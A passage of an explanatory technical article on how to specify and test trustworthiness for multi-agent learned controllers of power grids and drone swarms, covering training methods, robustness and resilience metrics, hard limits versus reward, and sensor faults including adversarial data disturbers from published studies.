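# Trustworthiness requirements for multi-agent learned controllers in power grids and robot fleets

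## What is a multi-agent learned controller, and what does it control?

A multi-agent learned controller is a team of computer programs that jointly run one physical system, such as the solar inverters on an electricity network or the drones in a swarm. Each program, called an agent, follows a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent can measure into an action. The policies are learned by trial and error, usually in a simulator, rather than being written by engineers. This process is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Training adjusts the policies so that actions that led to a high score become more likely.

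Conditions in real power grids and robot fleets are harsher than in simulators. Sensors give wrong readings, motors and switches fail, and a storm can take out several power lines within an hour, while people depend on the system for heat, light and safety. Before anyone lets a team of learned agents control such a system, they need some assurance that it will cope, but how much is enough is an open question.

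### The control loop

An automatic controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the physical system, the controller turns the measurements into a decision, and actuators (an inverter, a circuit breaker, a motor) carry it out. This changes the system, and the sensors measure it again. A household thermostat does this with one thermometer and one switch. A learned controller uses the same loop and replaces only the middle step, the decision rule, with a learned policy.

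A policy that works exactly as trained can still do harm. Its input is an observation, which may differ from the true state of the system because a meter is noisy or a message is late. Its output is a command, which a damaged actuator may not carry out correctly.

In a team of agents, several of these loops run through the same physical system. Each agent observes part of the system and all of them act at the same time, so one agent's action affects the others' measurements.

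### The team in symbols

The usual mathematical description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees everything, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the definition, which has these parts:

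- a set of N agents, numbered i = 1 to N;
- a state s, the complete and true condition of the system at one moment;
- an observation oᵢ for each agent, which depends on the state but also on chance, so that sensor noise enters the model here;
- an action aᵢ for each agent, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) that they make up together;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the team takes joint action a in state s;
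- a shared reward r(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i's policy πᵢ maps the history of its own observations and actions to its next action. The joint policy π is the set of all these policies, and training looks for the one with the highest expected total of discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

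Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for any system of useful size. If a single decision-maker sees the full state, a computer can solve the problem in time polynomial in its size, but for a team with partial views, Amato notes, the worst case is essentially doubly exponential. Training methods instead look for policies that score well, and a good score does not prove that no better policy exists or that nothing dangerous will happen. The definition also has no separate category for limits the team must never break, so a voltage limit is only a term in the reward unless someone adds such a category.

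### How a team learns

A controller that learns by trial and error will make errors, which nobody can allow on a live grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) states that interaction with the physical network is not possible during training. Controllers are therefore trained in a simulator, which can also give the training algorithm the state of the whole system at once, unlike the real world.

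Amato distinguishes training methods by how centralised they are. At one extreme, a single central policy chooses every agent's action during and after training. This gives the best coordination, but it needs fast, reliable communication, and the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The most common method is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any information the simulator has, including the true state and what the other agents are doing. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

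Central information helps because the agents all learn at once. Each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their policies, and the agent cannot observe the cause. A training algorithm that has access to every agent's actions does not have this problem.

Fully decentralised learning has no central training stage. Ding and Pournaras (2026) illustrate it with traffic signals in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*. Each junction first learns from its own queues and waiting times. It then sends a few neighbouring junctions a summary of what it has learned, such as the weights of its neural network, but not its raw data. It averages the neighbours' weights with its own and starts another round. They argue that this suits infrastructure, where the owners of substations or microgrids may be unwilling to pool their operating data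 and where a central trainer would be a single point of failure. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge a serious obstacle. If a junction stays congested, its controller cannot easily determine whether the cause is its own timing, too much traffic from upstream or too little room downstream, so it may learn the wrong lesson.

Three algorithms recur in the evidence on robustness, largely because *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested them in more than 82,000 experiments. All three train two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic guides the actor's training by estimating future reward, and is not used afterwards.

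*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced *MADDPG* (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each agent a central critic that takes in the whole team's observations and actions. Each actor outputs one definite action, so the algorithm adds random noise to that action to make the agents try new things. The noise typically lasts until training ends.

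*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes *MAPPO* (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one update can move a policy and uses a critic that can take in global information. Li and colleagues' version explores through an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours varied actions early on but still lets the policy settle into nearly fixed ones.

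*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces *HAPPO* (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation), which updates the agents one after another, so that each update accounts for the earlier ones. Like MAPPO, it has a central critic and an entropy bonus, but every agent has its own network.

That last difference concerns parameter sharing, which means giving all agents the same neural network. Sharing speeds up learning because every agent's experience trains the one network, but Kuba and colleagues use a toy game to show that it can also limit how well a team performs. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team scores only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. Agents with separate policies can learn to do this every time, but agents that share a policy can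 do no better than tossing coins, which for a team of six succeeds once in 32 tries on average.

### Six inverters on a 33-bus feeder

One example is voltage control on a local distribution network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open simulator for this task, which Li and colleagues later used for some of their tests. The smallest network has 33 buses, the points where lines, customers and generators connect. Six solar plants are connected at different points on the network, and each plant's inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, is one agent. The panels can produce 8.75 megawatts at their peak, but customers draw at most 3.5 megawatts, so on a sunny day power flows back towards the main grid.

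That raises the voltage. For a single line, the drop in voltage from the upstream end to the solar end is roughly

Δv ≈ [R(p_load − p_solar) + X(q_load − q_solar)] / v

where R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, p is active power, which does useful work, and q is reactive power, which surges back and forth in every cycle and does no net work but does shift the voltage. When solar output exceeds the load, the first term turns negative and the voltage at the solar end climbs above the voltage upstream. The inverter can push it down again by absorbing reactive power, which makes q_solar negative and the second term larger.

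The control loop runs every three minutes. The feeder has four regions, and each agent receives measurements only from its own: the customers' active and reactive power, the solar output, the reactive power from the previous step, and the voltages. The network owner collects these measurements and sends them to every inverter in the region, so a fault in that data feed could mislead two agents at once.

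Each agent then picks a number a between −0.8 and 0.8, the share of its available reactive power to inject (if positive) or absorb (if negative). An inverter has a fixed total capacity s, so less reactive power is available when the panels' output p is higher, and the agent's choice gives q = a√(s² − p²). Wang and colleagues set s at 1.2 times the panels' maximum output. An agent can therefore inject or absorb up to 0.96 times that maximum at night, but only about 0.53 times in full sun, when surplus solar power pushes the voltage up most.

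After each step all six agents receive the same reward:

r = −(average voltage penalty over all buses) − 0.1 × (average reactive power used per inverter)

The first part rewards keeping every bus near its nominal voltage, written as 1.0, with a permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. The second part rewards using little reactive power, a rough proxy for energy lost in the wires. These goals conflict because the setting that best corrects the voltage is seldom the one that wastes the least energy. Wang and colleagues tried several shapes for the voltage penalty. Their own is bowl-shaped, nearly flat inside the permitted range and steep outside it. Under their formula, the penalty is about 0.002 for a bus at 1.03 and 0.065 for a bus at 1.08.

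Because the reward averages over buses, it can hide a violation. One bus at 1.08 with all the others at 1.0 lowers the team's reward by about 0.002, almost the same as if every bus were at 1.03, which is within the limits. Wang and colleagues report a stricter figure when they test, the share of time steps in which all buses stay within the limits, but they do not train the policies on it.

A training episode covers 240 steps, or half a day. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward five hours ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. All six agents share one network, but each receives an identity number, which lets the network treat them differently and avoid the trap in the coin-tossing game. The load data are real records from Portugal and the solar data are real records from Belgium, but the wiring comes from a standard engineering test case, and no actual feeder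 has this combination.

### Transmission grids, drones and robotaxis

The task is different on the high-voltage transmission grid, where power spreads over all available lines according to physics, so operators cannot steer it from one generator to one customer. A line that carries too much power heats up and sags. Operators can relieve it through topology control, which changes the paths the power can take. They switch a line in or out, or split a substation so that some of its connections meet on one internal bar and the rest on another. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying generators to change their output is expensive.

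Most research on learned topology control uses Grid2Op, an open simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, and RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which began in 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the field. Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. If a line stays overloaded too long, the simulator disconnects it and its flow shifts to other lines. A blackout ends the episode early. Since the first competition, entries have typically done nothing until the load on some line passes a warning level, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). The first competition used a grid of 14 buses, and the 2026 edition uses one of 118, with a simulated opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

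Few of these controllers use multiple agents, and Wang and colleagues describe L2RPN as mainly a setting for centralised control. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, which puts one agent on each of the 20 lines of a 14-substation grid and adds a learned manager that decides which agent acts. On ten validation episodes of up to 8,064 steps, the grid lasted about 1,000 steps on average with no intervention and about 5,700 with a version of this controller. Doing nothing is a weak baseline, though, and because only one agent acts at a time, the agents have less to coordinate than six inverters that all act at once.

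In a drone swarm, each aircraft is an agent. In the simulator that Li and colleagues use, each agent controls its quadrotor's low-level movements. The tasks include holding a tight formation, swapping places among obstacles, and flying one group through another at speed without a head-on collision. Small errors matter more here than on a feeder, where the controller can correct a poor setting at the next step, three minutes later.

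A robotaxi fleet is not a team in this sense, though it looks similar from outside. Each car drives on its own policy, and the company does not train the cars jointly for a shared reward. The cars share the same software and the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck, so a software flaw can appear in many cars at once, and many cars can call on the same few people. The fleet is good evidence about these shared failures but poor evidence about learned coordination.

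### What controls the grid now, and why change it

The simplest way to control voltage on distribution feeders is droop control, a fixed local rule. Each inverter measures the voltage at its own terminals, absorbing reactive power when the voltage is above the set point and injecting it when the voltage is below, in proportion to the difference. Droop control needs no communication or knowledge of the network, but it does not account for conditions elsewhere. Optimal power flow instead uses a central computer with a model of the whole network to calculate the settings that minimize energy losses while keeping all voltages within limits.

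On transmission grids, human dispatchers watch the system around the clock and plan by the N-1 criterion, the rule that the grid must keep running after the loss of any single component. Engineers check it by working through the possible losses one at a time. For a quick estimate, they multiply the flow on the lost line by the fraction of it that will move to a given neighbour. If a line carrying 200 megawatts fails and the fraction is 0.3, the neighbour must take 60 megawatts more. If it has room for only 50, the operator has to adjust the system beforehand. The criterion does not cover two independent losses at once. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists N-1 security among the constraints that a learned controller would have to respect, along with voltage, heating and frequency limits.

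Protection relays operate beneath all this. They measure the current on a line and open a circuit breaker when it goes too high, within a fraction of a second and without needing anyone's approval. This protects the equipment but pushes the flow onto other lines, and a series of such trips can cause a blackout.

Learned controllers are attractive partly because they are fast. A trained policy needs only one pass through a neural network, whereas optimal power flow takes time to solve, and clouds can change solar output in the meantime. Another reason is the size of the task. A substation with ten connections has up to 1,024 arrangements, and van der Sar and colleagues point out that existing optimisation methods scale poorly when choosing the best arrangement for a whole grid. They also cite forecasts that Dutch electricity use will rise by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable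 generation falls by about 40%, which would leave dispatchers with fewer means of correcting more problems.

Speed alone is no longer a decisive reason to choose a learned controller. In the 2026 L2RPN edition, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) entered a controller with no learned decision rule, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. The controller uses simplified equations to pick out promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and takes the best. It completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and was fast enough for real-time use.

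The other argument is that operators often lack the good network model that optimal power flow depends on, especially at the local level, where records of cables and connections can be quite inaccurate. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage of MARL that it needs no exact model, but their own agents learned in a simulator that solves the power-flow equations at every step. Although the trained policy contains no explicit model, errors in the simulator's model can pass into it unnoticed.

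Wang and colleagues also compared MADDPG with droop control and optimal power flow. On a typical summer day and a typical winter day on the 33-bus feeder, all three kept the voltage at a difficult bus within limits. MADDPG wasted less energy than droop control and more than optimal power flow, though Wang and colleagues warn that they may not have tuned the droop rule as well as possible. On a larger network of 322 buses, in winter, the learned policy moved reactive power in the wrong direction and made both the losses and the voltage worse. They suspect this happened because a single policy covered all seasons and applied behavior learned from summer conditions in winter.

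## What would "trustworthy" have to mean in measurable terms?

Testing whether a controller is trustworthy requires deciding what to measure and what result counts as a pass. Li and colleagues start with robustness and resilience, using a city's power grid as an example. On an ordinary day, a robust controller keeps the grid stable despite noisy sensors, small voltage swings and local changes in demand. An earthquake may cause a blackout that no controller could prevent. In that case, robustness is how much performance remains during the disaster, and resilience is how well the grid returns to normal afterwards.

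### Robustness and resilience

Both quantities build on the expected return, the expected total of discounted reward. Let U be the uncertainty set and u one perturbation drawn from it at random, such as a particular error on the voltage meters. The robustness of a joint policy π is

J_robust(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s₀∼ρ₀} [r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | u active]

where ρ₀ is the distribution of normal starting states. To estimate this, a tester starts the system normally, keeps the perturbation on for the whole episode, adds up the reward and averages over many draws of u. Resilience is

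J_resilience(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s_u∼ρ_u} [r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | u ended]

where s_u is the disturbed state in which the perturbation has left the system. Time counts from that moment, and nothing further goes wrong during the episode.

The resilience formula has two weaknesses as a requirement. First, in Li and colleagues' tests, the recovery episode begins from whatever state the policy reached under the perturbation. A policy that coped well starts from a milder state, so its resilience score partly repeats its robustness score. Second, with the discount factor used on the 33-bus feeder, a reward 24 hours ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The score therefore barely depends on whether the voltage is back to normal by the next day, and a requirement needs a separate deadline for recovery.

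Other papers use the term "resilience" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of metrics, adopts a definition that includes withstanding a disruption as well as recovering from it, which covers most of what Li and colleagues call robustness. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) computes separate scores for rebound and stability at several levels of stress. A supplier's claim that a controller is "resilient" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to measure it.

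A policy can be resilient without being robust, as Li and colleagues show with pairs of simulated quadrotors. In one task, each drone had its own target, and the test added small errors to both drones' observations, chosen to mislead them. While the errors continued, the drones reached roughly the right area but drifted off their targets, so the team was not robust. It was still resilient, because the drones flew to their targets normally when they started from the disturbed state with no further errors.

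In another task both drones shared one target, and the test added more and larger obstacles. The drones still reached the target, with minor collisions. The recovery test then took the extra obstacles away and started the drones close to the target. One accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and neither could settle. This team was robust but not resilient. (The headings in the paper's appendix have the two labels the wrong way round.)

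The drones in the second task were undamaged. Li and colleagues attribute the trouble to the drones starting much closer than usual, in an unfamiliar situation that the policy could not tell from similar ones that called for a different response. A grid controller that has only started from normal days might have the same difficulty when it starts with several lines already out of service.

### Average, worst case or a cap on probability

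Li and colleagues' formulas average over perturbations, but a buyer or regulator could choose another standard. If J(π, u) is the expected return under perturbation u, the main options are:

- the average, E_{u∼U}[J(π, u)];
- the worst case, the lowest J(π, u) for any u in U;
- a probability cap, P(the system breaks a stated limit) ≤ δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose policies A and B each run the same small transmission grid, and each day's score ranges from 0 for a blackout to 100 for a perfect day. Every disturbed day has one of three faults. All the numbers are invented.

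| | Share of disturbed days | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy meters | 90% | 98 | 90 |
| One dead meter | 9% | 95 | 88, with a brief overload |
| One lost line | 1% | 0, blackout | 60, with a brief overload |
| Average score | | 96.8 | 89.5 |
| Worst score | | 0 | 60 |
| Probability of any overload | | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of a blackout | | 1% | 0% |

Policy A has the higher average, but its score of 96.8 doesn't show that the grid blacks out every time it loses a line. If every day were disturbed, that would mean three or four blackouts a year. A would keep the higher average until lines were lost on about 12% of disturbed days. B does much better in the worst case. With a probability cap, the result depends on which event is capped. Only A meets a 2% cap on overloads, and only B meets a 0.1% cap on blackouts.

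The worst case also depends on what the uncertainty set contains. If the set excludes the lost line, A scores higher on this standard too, by 95 to 88. Adding a storm that neither policy could survive would reduce both scores to 0, so the standard could not rank them.

The true worst case is hard to find. When Li and colleagues vary the environment, they run 50 episodes with randomly drawn settings and report the worst, whereas their formula uses an average. If a dangerous combination of settings fills 1% of the uncertainty set, 50 random draws will miss it about 60% of the time.

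A requirement can also set a limit but be checked with an average. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) test a single simulated delivery vehicle. Before training, they required it to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy ran out, to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and to have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle. They count the results as a pass: in 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle 7.56% of the time.

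The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the test checked only the average. If a quarter of missions spent 40 steps in the unsafe zones and the rest spent 8, the average would still be 16. The random starting positions also hid a weakness. In 250 further trials that started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so it failed both requirements.

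A common safety training method has a similar gap. It assigns each violation a score and limits the expected total. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) points out that this limit only indirectly constrains the probability of reaching an unsafe state. An expected overload of one minute a day could mean one harmless minute every day, or a single overload of nearly 17 hours every 1,000 days.

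### Metrics for a grid controller

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose quantities that a tester can record on a simulated grid. They study one learned controller, meant to recommend actions to a human dispatcher, on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. Their tests falsify the controller's inputs and leave the grid itself intact, so they cover bad data and not broken equipment. The main metrics compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one:

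- Lost reward is the total reward of the undisturbed run minus that of the disturbed run.
- Changed decisions are the steps at which the controller picks a different action because of the perturbation. Tjhay and colleagues report them per 1,000 steps and also score how similar the two actions are.
- Steps until grid failure are the steps for which the grid stays in a permitted state.
- Reward per action is the total reward divided by the number of steps at which the controller does anything at all. It falls if false data cause needless switching, even when the total reward holds up.
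- The area between the reward curves adds up the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed rewards from the moment the perturbation begins.

Tjhay and colleagues also measure how long the reward takes to reach its lowest point and how long it then takes to recover. Suppose the undisturbed controller earns 10 at every step, and the disturbed one earns 10, 6, 4, 8 and 10. The lost reward and the area between the curves are both 12. Over the same period the two metrics are nearly the same sum, although they classify one under robustness and the other under resilience. The two times add information about how the loss is spread over the steps. Here the reward falls for two steps and recovers for two, whereas a loss of 1 at each of twelve steps would give the same total without that fall and recovery.

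Some of these figures can mislead on their own. Recovery time runs from the lowest reward to the highest reward after it, even if that is far below normal. If the disturbed rewards were 10, 6, 4, 5 and 5, recovery would take one step, though the controller would be earning half its usual reward. Tjhay and colleagues therefore also report the highest reward reached. Reward per action can rise when a false reading leads the controller to do nothing. Their resilience figures can't be compared with Li and colleagues', because the perturbations can continue while the controller recovers.

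Tjhay and colleagues link their metrics to two properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), part of an ISO series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and they measure it by changed decisions. Reachability is whether an agent controlled by the network can reach a given set of states, such as a blackout, in a given environment. They measure it by the number of steps until grid failure.

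The match is only partial, because a stability criterion has to hold over a whole stated range of inputs, not just a set of examples, and Tjhay and colleagues average over 35 episodes. In an environment with chance events, ISO also expresses reachability as a probability, which cannot be determined from an average number of steps. For example, a controller that always fails halfway through an 8,064-step episode and one that fails at once in half its episodes and never in the rest would both last about 4,000 steps on average, but the first is certain to fail and the second has an even chance of surviving.

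The changed-decisions metric suits a controller that picks from a list of switching actions, but it also needs adapting for a team of inverters. An inverter agent outputs a number, which almost any noise will alter slightly, so nearly every decision would count as changed. ISO's related sensitivity property fits better because it sets a threshold on how far the output may move. The tester should report results for each agent as well as for the team. If each of six agents independently changes 5% of its decisions, the joint action changes about 26% of the time.

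None of these metrics includes a pass mark, and Tjhay and colleagues leave setting one to future work. ISO's 2025 draft of Part 3 of the same standard requires developers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. A threshold can apply to the drop in performance, the share of failed tests or the estimated probability of a violation. The draft also warns that sampling can miss sequences of actions that lead to failure. In June 2026, ISO listed the draft as awaiting final approval.

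### Why a reward score cannot replace a limit

A reward adds different quantities together, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore reduces the reward as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. Developers choose these numbers to help a policy learn, not to set how much harm is acceptable. The 33-bus feeder's reward is an average over buses, so gains at some buses can similarly offset losses at others.

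A physical failure can occur even when the average across the system is safe. A relay trips a line when the current passes the relay's setting, however lightly loaded the other lines are. Two drones can collide while the average distance between drones in the swarm is large.

Some recent studies of single grid controllers report more than the reward. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also reports the share of time steps with an overloaded line, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports the peak loading and how each episode ended. An overload rate also needs a limit on how long each overload lasts. In a four-week Grid2Op episode, a rate of 1% amounts to nearly seven hours. Overloads scattered over single five-minute steps might not disconnect any line, but a continuous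 overload of nearly seven hours would.

Safety limits are also hard to convey alongside performance goals when the limits seldom come into play or apply only under certain conditions, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Suppose that running the lines close to their ratings earns one extra point a day and causes a blackout once in 10,000 days. The penalty for a blackout must exceed 10,000 points before a policy that avoids it scores better on average, and a training run of a few thousand simulated days may never include one.

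*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation could be catastrophic, and penalties for preferences and recoverable breaches. Its examples of the first kind include collisions and voltage limits. Enforcing a hard limit requires an accurate model and tends to make the controller more cautious, and sometimes no available action satisfies every limit. After a storm, for example, an operator may be unable to keep all customers connected and all lines within their ratings. The requirement therefore has to state which limit to relax first, for example that the operator should disconnect some customers rather than overload a line. Reward is still useful for choosing among policies that meet the limits.

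A tester also needs to measure the policy's behaviour separately from that of any safety layer around it. *FLARE* (2026), a simulated test of language-model agents that restore power on a feeder, counts unsafe proposals separately from customers restored. A guard rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action reached the simulated grid. A count of violations on the grid alone would have been zero, hiding the agents' unsafe proposals. These agents are not a trained team, but the same problem applies to one.

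### What a full requirement states

A requirement must specify both the hazard and the limit. The hazard should include how many agents are affected, because Li and colleagues found that robustness to a small perturbation of every agent does not imply robustness to a larger perturbation of one. The limit must stay fixed while the hazard varies. In Li and colleagues' voltage tests, the uncertainty set includes the reward's weight on reactive power and the voltage limits, with the upper limit ranging from 0.705 to 1.305, so we cannot tell from the return whether the voltage stayed below 1.05.

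The table shows the form requirements could take. The figures are invented, except for the feeder's voltage range. Each limit would also need a maximum probability of violation.

| Hazard | Range | Agents affected | Duration | Limit that must hold | Time allowed for recovery | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy voltage meters on a feeder | Errors up to 2% | All six | Continuous | Every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 | None, as the limit holds throughout | Droop control |
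| Lost data feed in one region | No new readings | Two | Up to 1 hour | Every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 | 6 minutes after data return | Droop control on the two inverters |
| Inverter stuck at one setting | Any setting it can produce | One | Up to 24 hours | No bus outside 0.95 to 1.05 for more than 6 minutes | 6 minutes after repair | Disconnect the inverter |
| Loss of a transmission line | Any single line | Agents at both ends | Up to 8 hours | No line above its rating for more than 10 minutes | 15 minutes after the line returns | Dispatcher takes control |
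| Severe storm | Up to five lines lost within an hour | All in the storm's path | Up to 12 hours | No overload long enough to trip another line | 90% of customers reconnected within 24 hours | Dispatcher disconnects customers in a set order |
| Faulty position signal in a drone swarm | Errors up to 0.5 metres | Up to half the swarm | Up to 30 seconds | At least 2 metres between any two drones | Formation restored within 20 seconds | Hover, then land one at a time |

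A controller could pass the test in every row and still fail when two hazards occur together. A storm can bring down lines, stop meters from reporting and cut communication links within the same hour. ISO's draft therefore requires developers to test meaningful combinations of perturbations, and to test each perturbation separately where possible.

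## What do noisy or missing sensor readings do to the controller?

A wrong reading can disturb even the agents whose own sensors work. Consider two solar inverters under droop control at neighbouring buses on a feeder, both at the nominal voltage of 1.0, which is also their set point. For an excess reading of 0.01, an inverter absorbs enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 0.01 at its own bus and by 0.005 at the other. (All these numbers are invented.)

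Now the first meter becomes faulty and reads 0.03 too high. The first inverter absorbs reactive power, which pulls both voltages down. The second has a working meter, so it injects reactive power to bring its own voltage back up. If both adjust gradually, the voltages settle at 0.986 on the first bus, where the meter shows 1.016, and 0.996 on the second. The first inverter is still lowering a voltage that is already too low, while the second injects reactive power to counteract it.

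With a neural network controller, there is no guarantee that a small sensor error will cause only a small mistake. *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that small changes to the input can lead to drastically different control decisions. If two switching actions score almost equally, a slight error can change which one a topology controller picks.

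Even an accurate reading can be ambiguous. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, point out that the best response to the same voltage at one bus can vary with conditions at the other buses. A reading of 1.03 per unit might come from the inverter's own solar panels or from surplus power further along the line. Li and colleagues call a similar confusion state aliasing, and say it is why the drones could not settle at their shared target. Noise makes this worse because more situations then fit the same reading.

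### Kinds of sensor fault

Sensor faults differ in how long they last and how easily an operator can spot them. Suppose the true voltage at a bus is 1.03 per unit.

- **Random noise.** The meter reads 1.028, then 1.033, then 1.029. The errors scatter around zero, so averaging several readings removes much of them.
- **Bias.** The meter always reads 0.02 too low. Averaging does not help. A drifting sensor has a bias that grows over time.
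- **Dropped or frozen values.** A lost reading may arrive as a zero, which is easy to notice. A frozen meter repeats its last value, which looks normal until conditions change.
- **Delay.** The reading is correct but old. An agent may correct a deviation that it has already dealt with, and overshoot.
- **Deliberate manipulation.** An attacker chooses the errors that do the most harm, often keeping each one small enough to escape detection.

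### Three disturbers on a 14-bus grid

Tjhay and colleagues tested several of these faults on their pre-trained topology controller. They built three programs, called disturbers, that falsify the controller's readings of generation, demand and line flows.

The random disturber simulates faults in the data system. At each five-minute step, it starts a new error with a fixed probability, which Tjhay and colleagues varied from 20% to 100%. Each error affects one reading, which the disturber sets to zero one time in five and otherwise multiplies by a random factor. Errors last six steps (30 minutes) on average, so about one reading is wrong at any moment with the 20% setting and about six with the 100% setting.

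The gradient-based disturber acts at every step. It nudges each reading slightly up and down to see how the controller's score for its preferred action changes, then shifts all the readings in the directions that lower that score. It needs no access to the controller's internal workings. No reading may move by more than 10%, a cap Tjhay and colleagues took from Zheng and colleagues, who stated that state estimation cannot detect errors up to that size. Control rooms use state estimation software to check measurements against each other and against the equations of power flow. The cap therefore represents an attack that would pass the operator's checks, though the real threshold would depend on how many spare measurements a grid has.

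The third disturber learns by trial and error when and how to attack. At each step it can do nothing, use errors of up to 10% to push the controller towards a particular action, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

The table gives the results, averaged over 35 episodes. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the new action is identical to the original.

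| Disturber | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the changed actions | Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | Total reward and steps until failure, relative to no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 47 | Both above 90% |
| Random, 40% | 14.8 | 0.005 | 146 | Both above 90% |
| Random, 60% | 19.3 | 0.005 | 55 | Both above 90% |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 0.004 | 111 | Both above 90% |
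| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 78 | At least one below 90% |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 0.240 | 10 | Both above 90% |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | 109 | Both below 30% |

Random errors reduced the total reward only slightly, but the reward per action fell considerably because the controller switched equipment more often. The gradient-based disturber had little effect overall, though reward per action rose above 120% of normal, which means the controller acted less often.

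The learned disturber caused only about 1.6 times as many changed decisions as the random one at its highest setting, yet the grid failed in less than a third of the usual time. The learned disturber's choice of when and what to disturb probably explains much of the difference. But it could also use errors far larger than 10%, and Tjhay and colleagues do not report the harm from the two kinds of error separately. The experiment therefore does not show that errors too small to detect can black out this grid. Some of the extreme values might fail a simple check for physically impossible readings.

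The area between the reward curves is a poor way to compare the disturbers. It is larger for random errors at 40% than at 100%, which suggests that chance plays a large part over 35 episodes. It is also larger for random errors at 40% than for the learned disturber, because a per-step figure leaves out everything lost after a blackout. Recovery times separate the disturbers better. Under random errors, the grid took between 288 and 339 steps on average, or roughly a day, to go from its furthest departure from the undisturbed state back to its closest match. Under the learned disturber, it took 1,057 steps, or 3.7 days.

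These results all come from one controller on a small grid, so they cannot show how an error spreads between agents. The simulated controller also acted directly, but in the intended use a dispatcher would see each recommendation first.

### Ordinary meter noise

Normal meter errors seem to do much less harm. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested a single learned controller on a model of a real German grid with simulated future demand. The controller measures only 10% of the buses and relieves overloads and voltage problems by cutting back solar output, car charging and heat pumps. The learned policy acts only when a separate classifier detects a violation somewhere in the grid.

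The controller reduced the total size of violations by 98.9% with perfect readings and by 98.8% with noise based on the manufacturer's stated accuracy. Errors in the controller's model of the grid had a much larger effect, lowering the reduction to 79.6%. Noise also caused the classifier to miss 15 violations instead of 4 and raise 49 false alarms instead of 7, but most of these mistakes occurred close to the limit, so they added little to the total.

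Yuan and colleagues tested a team of controllers for 13 solar inverters on a 49-bus model of the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego. They used 22 days of campus data to train the controllers to imitate optimal power flow solutions, and varied how many of the other inverters' voltages each controller received. They then added random errors to the voltage readings. An error of 0.5% is typical of American smart meters, and 1% is the largest that power systems allow, according to the paper. The cost in the table combines voltage deviations and energy losses over one day, and was 2.3757 without control.

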